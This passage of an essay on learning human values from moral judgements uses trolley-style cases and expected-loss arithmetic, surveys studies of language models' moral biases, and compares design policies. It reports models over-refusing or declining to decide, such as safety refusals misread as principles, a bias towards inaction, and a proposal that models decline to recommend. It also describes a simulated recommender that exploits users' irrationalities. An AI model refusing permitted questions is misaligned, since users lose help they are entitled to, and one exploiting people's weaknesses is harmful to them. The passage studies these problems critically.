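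Here too, asking the 80% question and always following the answer is worse than not asking, because the loss would be 12.8. The learner should keep the refusal on record even if the woman calls it an error. Only a question that she answered correctly more than about 94% of the time could justify discarding the refusal.

High stakes can also favour discarding a doubtful value. If the refusal would prevent the learner from recommending urgent treatment, *E* might be 100 and *D* only 10. The expected loss would then be 40 from recording it and 6 from discarding it.

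Whether people can undo a mistake matters too. Suppose the loss of 10 builds up at 1 a year, and somebody notices and corrects a wrongly recorded value after two years. That mistake then causes a loss of only 2. Discarding a real value still causes a loss of 10 if it leads straight to an act that nobody can undo. The expected loss is then 0.8 for recording the refusal and 6 for discarding it. This is a good argument for keeping doubtful values, but it depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and people may take longer to notice a system that does too little than one that does something terrible.

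Finally, the learner may use one record many times. If the woman's refusal guides 1,000 decisions with the stakes of the first example, asking the 80% question once saves 2,000 instead of 2. A reconsideration test with several sessions could therefore be worth running for a judgement that will guide a thousand decisions, even though it would be far too much work for one.

### How one record affects other cases

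People will rarely ask a machine about the footbridge case, so the record matters mainly because the learner will apply it to other cases. Suppose a hospital expects a drug trial on sedated patients to kill one of them and produce results that save four other people. It asks whether it may run the trial without the patients' consent. A learner that had discarded the woman's refusal and kept only her preference for fewer deaths would approve the trial. It would also let the surgeon in Thomson's Transplant case take the young man's organs. It would not treat either as a hard case, because nothing in its reward function would weigh against reducing deaths.

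An embedded confusion can spread just as widely. Suppose a learner has seen only the woman's refusal to push, and concludes that she counts one death she causes by acting as equal to six she allows. This fits her refusal, since six is more than five. A health service then asks about a disease that will kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 2. The learner counts the 2 deaths as 12 and advises against the vaccine. If the service follows this advice for a million children, 800 more of them will die.

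A woman's objection to using people gives her no reason to oppose the vaccine, because the vaccine doesn't save some children by means of the deaths of others. The learner went wrong by generalising from one case. Her verdict on the switch would have exposed the mistake, since she is willing to throw it even though that action also causes a death.

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that advises letting an operation go ahead if a hospital has already scheduled it, but advises against arranging the same operation if nobody has, even though the patient's condition and the risks are the same.

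A learner can also apply a real value too broadly. Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, points out that sharing resources fairly requires comparing people, whereas Kant's ethics forbids measuring one person's worth against another's. Suppose two patients need the same donated kidney. A rule against using people allows the hospital to choose between them, since choosing one patient doesn't use either of them. But a learner that recorded the rule as "never weigh one person against another" could not allocate the kidney. Rathje suspects that a language model might switch between the two ways of thinking depending on whether the wording makes someone seem more like a person or more like a resource. His argument for this hypothesis is theoretical.

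### Storing reasons instead of verdicts

In all these cases, the learner needs information about *why* the woman refused. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) makes a proposal that would let the learner store this information. He starts from the problem that people have many preferences they never get a chance to show. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from more basic values that the cousin probably has, such as health.

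The same kind of inference works in both directions. If Miriam gets a flu shot, a simple program might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. A better program would infer that she wants to avoid flu and believes that the shot will help, and could then predict what she thinks of other ways to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome *o* as

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σᵢ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ).

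Here *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. Each Impact term is how much *o* changes the expected value of another outcome *x*ᵢ by making *x*ᵢ more or less likely. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes the shot will cut her risk from 40% to 10%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 4 to 1, so the shot is worth 3 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, the shot is worth nothing to her, but a program that had stored only the number 3 would still recommend it.

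We can use the same idea for the footbridge. This table shows what a learner would recommend in three new cases if it stored only the woman's verdict, or stored one of three explanations for it:

| What the learner stores | Drop the man through a trapdoor to save five? | Take one person's organs to save five? | Give the vaccine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses to push people off bridges | No guidance | No guidance | No guidance |
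| Using a person counts as six deaths | No | No | Yes |
| Causing a death by acting counts as six deaths | No | No | No |
| Only deaths count, and alarm stopped her from pushing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So a stored reason can reduce both risks. If the reason is right, the learner will keep a constraint where it applies and won't extend an alarm or a doubt to cases where neither is relevant. The learner can also use the reasons to choose its next question. Asking about the trapdoor separates the last row from the two above it, and asking about the vaccine separates those two from each other.

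But the learner still has to find the right reason, and all three fit what she did on the footbridge. A wrong reason can also do more harm than a wrong verdict because it applies to more cases. Asking her for her reason will help only if she knows it, and some of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants seem to have chosen a principle to fit a feeling.

The formula also has limits. Reasons eventually run out, leaving *r*(*o*), something that a person values for its own sake. If the woman's objection to using people is one of these basic values, no deeper value can confirm it. Because the formula gives every value a finite number, enough lives would always outweigh her objection, so it cannot represent someone who would refuse to use a person however many lives were at stake.

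### Evidence from language models

Language models give some idea of how often such mistakes happen in practice, because developers train them partly on people's judgements and then release them to advise on all kinds of cases. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in four studies. In the first, they gave four models and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas and 9 choices between self-interest and the common good. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

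404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose to help others about half the time when helping required a change of course. When helping only meant carrying on as before, they chose it 99.25% of the time, so they weren't simply selfish. People helped about half the time in both cases. The models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this bias was between 9.8 and 33.7 percentage points for the models, and 4.6 points for people.

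To find out where the biases came from, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only gone through *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. The other two had also been fine-tuned, one as a chatbot and the other, called Centaur, on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases, so Cheung and colleagues trace them to chatbot fine-tuning. Maier told Dolan that this training reflected what the company and its users considered good behaviour. If so, the training may have turned people's approval of cautious answers into a general preference for doing nothing, which would be an embedded confusion.

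The comparison covers one family of models and doesn't identify which training examples were responsible. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trace cognitive biases in general to pretraining. Both accounts could be partly right if pretraining leaves a weak tendency that fine-tuning strengthens.

Lee and colleagues designed a stricter test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend will put it down if you ask. In the second, he will put it down unless you stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will ask the friend in the first version and let him proceed in the second. Answering "no" both times means doing nothing, even though the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

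The researchers tested eight models, most of them small or several generations old. The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models gave two "no" answers less often than smaller ones in the same family. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of pairs, so it was biased towards acting instead. The rates of two "no" answers are higher than we should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers selected scenarios on which moral theories disagreed. The eight models averaged about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the full set.

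Prompting a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average, but it also produced more cases where the model acted both times. Asking for a tentative answer and then for arguments against it made omission bias worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which has already answered "no" may use the extra reasoning to defend that answer.

Two "no" answers don't always reveal a mistake, however. A person might sincerely believe that it would be wrong to kill the deer herself but that she has no duty to stop somebody else from killing it. Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not imply that acting is morally better than doing nothing, or the reverse. Calling the pattern a bias in a particular person therefore requires a normative assumption.

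Newer models have related problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 20 dilemmas. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". Huang also varied the order and labels of the answers, to separate a bias towards a word from a bias towards a position. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one such bias. Some of the smaller biases may be due to chance, because Huang did not correct for making many comparisons. Others were large. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a bias of 0.42 towards affirmative verdicts, on a scale with a maximum of 1, which an ordinary test with reversed questions would have missed.

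When the models stated their decisions in their own words instead, the results were much more stable. The decisions correlated well with the models' graded ratings of each option, and two other models that read the answers agreed 99.3% of the time on what the decision was. So someone who wants moral advice from a model would do better to ask for a decision in plain text than for a "yes" or "no".

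### A constraint that did not transfer

The language models may also be an example of a transferable value being lost. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas. On average, the models chose to intervene 64% of the time, and people 52%. Some of the human figures come from a trolley-problem website, whose visitors may not be typical of the public.

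With no moral instructions, GPT-4 refused to push the man off the footbridge or declined to decide in about 94% of trials. But in the transplant case it consistently chose to take the healthy person's organs. When the researchers told it that human dignity forbids treating anyone as a mere means, however many lives this would save, it never pushed the man but still took the organs. It may have learned the usual verdict on the footbridge case without the reason for it.

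The reasoning model o3-mini behaved differently. Only the instruction about dignity stopped it from pushing, but it declined to take the organs in 72% of trials with no instruction and in every trial with the dignity instruction. It was worse at compromise. When the researchers asked it to balance dignity against the number of lives, it intervened in 73% of all the dilemmas, compared with 76% with no instruction.

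Cheung and colleagues found that models do too little, while Engel and colleagues found that they intervene too often. The difference may come partly from the dilemmas and partly from how the researchers posed them. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' answers.

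Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, traced one apparent moral difference between models to the wording of the question. Earlier researchers had found GPT-4o less willing than the reasoning model o1-mini to divert the trolley. Himmelreich tested four current OpenAI models and found that the question "Should I...?" had triggered safety refusals in GPT-4o. When he asked whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, all four models approved. In the footbridge case, the reasoning models tended to favour pushing more than the others did, but they often refused to answer or opposed it. Researchers can therefore mistake a refusal to answer for a moral principle, just as they can mistake a person's alarm for one.

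### Comparing the policies

A learner can keep both explanations of the woman's refusal, with their probabilities, and look for an action that is acceptable under each, rather than recording or discarding the refusal.

Suppose a hospital wants to test an emergency treatment on unconscious patients. It can enrol them without asking anyone, exclude them all, or ask their relatives. Asking relatives is a compromise, because a relative's consent isn't the patient's own and the delay makes the trial less useful. With the probabilities from the first example, the costs might be:

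| Option | Cost if the refusal was a value | Cost if the refusal was an error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol without asking | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Exclude them all | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Ask relatives | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

Asking the relatives is the best option for a learner that is unsure which explanation is right, but a learner that had settled on either one would never do it. The unsure learner would also gain nothing here by asking the woman the 80% question, because it should ask the relatives whatever she answered.

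The weakness of this policy is that it requires a common scale. The 10 for violating a constraint and the 10 for losing a useful trial come from different accounts of what she values, and we can't infer from her behaviour how to compare them. If the learner counted a violated constraint as infinitely bad, even a 1% probability that she held one would decide every case. The learner could instead treat the worst outcome under each account as equally bad, but that is another normative assumption.

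Asking is most useful when the answer could change what the learner does and the person is likely to answer well. The learner should therefore save its questions for judgements it will use often and for cases where its candidate reasons conflict.

*Deferring* means following the person's present wishes and letting her change them. In the first example, this results in a loss of 4 as long as she keeps refusing, and it requires no theory of her errors. But it doesn't settle what to do when she is absent or when two people with an equal say disagree. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* describes a related proposal by Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu. They tested versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude on choices such as whether to fund worker safety or environmental protection. The models rated these choices as very difficult but made the same choice in almost every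 trial. The researchers want models to explain the moral ambiguity and decline to recommend anything. This makes sense when the user can decide instead, but a system that controls the trolley's switch would leave five people to die if it declined to act.

A preference for *reversible actions* has a similar problem. It works well when the learner can wait, for example by delaying a drug trial for a month while it consults more people. But on the footbridge both choices are irreversible, because either the man dies or the five do. The policy can also hide an omission bias. Postponing an operation looks reversible, but the patient's illness may get worse, so the learner has to count what happens while it waits.

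The learner could also *correct facts and leave values alone*. It would tell the woman whether the push will work and accept whatever she then decides. This is the easiest policy to defend but, like the factual standard of error, it does not correct for alarm or unfinished moral learning. A designer who wants to correct for those as well has to decide which judgements are errors. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that many biases are useful shortcuts, so removing biases from language models requires an ethical choice about which to keep.

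These policies work better together than separately. Correcting facts is usually a good first step because it takes little effort and removes one explanation. By keeping the remaining explanations open, the learner can then tell whether it needs to ask anything more. Deferring to the person suits decisions that mainly affect her. Preferring reversible actions helps only if waiting does little harm.

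### The danger of knowing people's weaknesses

Most of these policies require the learner to have some information about how people go wrong, which another system could use against them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that the worst case is a system that has learned people's irrationalities but not their values. Such a system can influence people only by exploiting their weaknesses, whereas one that has learned only their values has to offer them something they want.

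They illustrate this with a simulated video service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Its goal is for the user to watch the whole video. Five numbers describe how each video matches the user's preferences, such as the kind of story she likes, and five describe how it plays on her irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The probability that she finishes it is

exp(−Δ*ᴿ*² − Δ*ᵖ*²),

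where Δ*ᴿ* measures how far the video is from her preferences and Δ*ᵖ* how far its tricks are from the ones that work on her. Her benefit from watching is 10 − 100Δ*ᴿ*², so it depends only on her preferences.

Suppose one video doesn't suit her tastes (Δ*ᴿ*² = 0.3) but exploits her weaknesses perfectly (Δ*ᵖ*² = 0). She has a 74% chance of finishing it and will be worse off by 20. Another video suits her well (Δ*ᴿ*² = 0.05), but its tricks hardly work on her (Δ*ᵖ*² = 0.6). She has a 52% chance of finishing that one and will be better off by 5, but the service recommends the first.

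In simulations with 150 users, a service that knew everything about them got about 77% of its videos watched to the end, but left users worse off by about 2.4 on average. A service that always chose the video they would most prefer got 46% watched to the end, but left them better off by about 3. Two other services got equally many videos watched, but the one that started out knowing only people's irrationalities did them more harm than the one that started out knowing only their preferences. The difference in harm narrowed as each service learned the rest from what people watched.

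Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a machine should learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases first and deducing their values from behaviour. Their model supports the narrower conclusion that most of the harm came from aiming for completed videos. Every service with that goal left its users worse off, including the one that started out knowing their preferences. They also assume from the start that people get no value from cliffhangers. And a learner cannot ignore irrationality, because it needs a model of people's errors to infer values from behaviour. It would be safer to get more of the evidence from what people say after reflection, and to keep the error model away from any system that profits when people make mistakes.

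### Is it paternalistic to correct people's values?

*Paternalism* means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. A critic could object that correcting people's values is paternalistic even when the learner is right. People are entitled to run their own lives and make their own mistakes. A learner that replaces a person's choice with the one she would make if she were wiser denies her that right, and it relies on its designers' view of what counts as wiser.

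De Font-Reaulx considers whether a machine should help a man to smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes that it will hardly affect his health. Buying the cigarettes without comment would exploit his ignorance, while secretly leaving them off the shopping list would override him. The machine can instead tell him about the risks and then do as he asks. This respects his judgement more than either alternative, because it gives him the information he needs to decide for himself.

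That reply also works for some errors that aren't factual. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit has two conflicting wishes, and a machine that buys his cigarettes isn't neutral between them. It can point out the conflict and ask which wish to follow. The objection does rule out secret correction. If a learner treats one of a person's judgements as an error, it should show her the correction and let her reverse it. It should also give her the evidence on both sides, since a machine that chooses which facts she sees can steer her to almost any answer.

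The footbridge case is different because the woman's own good is not at stake. Six other people may live or die, so overriding her refusal would not be paternalistic in the ordinary sense. The harder question is who has the authority to decide. Engel and colleagues compare GPT to "an elitist ruler" that imposes its own morality on the public, and they argue that in legal cases this choice belongs to democratically legitimate bodies. A company that removed a model's refusal to use people as a means would be making moral policy for all of the model's millions of users. Deferring to each user would not solve this either, because some users would be willing to push. Neither a patient nor a machine that has learned her values should get to decide that a stranger must give up his organs, even though she can decide whether to risk an operation herself.
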